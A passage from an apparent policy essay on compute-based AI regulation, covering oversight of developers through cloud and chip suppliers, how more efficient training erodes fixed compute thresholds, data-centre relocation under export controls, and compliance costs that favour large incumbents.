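Anthropic is the easiest of the three to regulate through other companies, because it depends on so many of them. A government that relied only on cloud companies and lenders would therefore supervise Anthropic much more closely than Google, which owns more computing power than anyone else. Inspecting companies that own their chips would partly correct this imbalance, as would a register of chip sales, which Heim and colleagues also suggest. Broadcom and TSMC could confirm roughly how many TPUs Google receives, but not what Google does with them.

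### Will these levers last?

More efficient training weakens any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using less than 10^25 after about 27 months, which would put the new model below both the EU's threshold and California's. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took only a third of the compute in the EU's threshold.

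Regulators can respond by changing the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold or designate a model below it as risky, and a California agency must review that state's definitions every year from 2027. These changes are enough for monitoring whichever models are most advanced at the time. They don't help much with a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the danger stays the same while the cost of training such a model falls. A law aimed at that kind of danger has to depend on what a model can do in tests.

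Thresholds are also based on only a small part of a developer's computing, most of which goes to experiments and serving users. But a threshold only determines who has to follow the rules, which can cover more than the training run. California, for example, requires large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

A threshold based on all the computing a company uses for research in a year would be harder to avoid than one based on a single training run. It would cover Anthropic however small its individual runs became, and the companies that rent computing to Anthropic could supply most of the figures. Outsiders' estimates of Google's computing are far too uncertain to use for this purpose.

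Strict rules in one country may drive data centres to another, as export controls already have. When BIS restricted chip sales to China, demand rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. Chinese companies could use data centres in those countries to rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy in China.

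The best response to relocation is to use rules that don't depend on where the chips are. The EU's law applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trains the model. BIS's new rule covers American chips in any country, although it would be less effective if Chinese chips became a good substitute. Host countries may also cooperate. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard. Taxes on cloud use or reporting duties in a single state would be easier to escape, but a developer would still have to find a new site with enough power, which can take years.

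The objection that rules entrench the largest owners is harder to answer. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's current spending on computing but 7% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. California largely avoids this problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties.

Power and export rules offer less protection for newcomers. The Texas pause lets data centres that already have power keep running but makes new ones wait. Under a draft contract for the state's large power users, new customers would pay the full cost of their connection, which is easier for cash-rich companies. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November for five countries also favours established American companies, which are exempt. For example, a Malaysian cloud start-up has to wait for a licence to install chips that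 Google can install in Malaysia without one.
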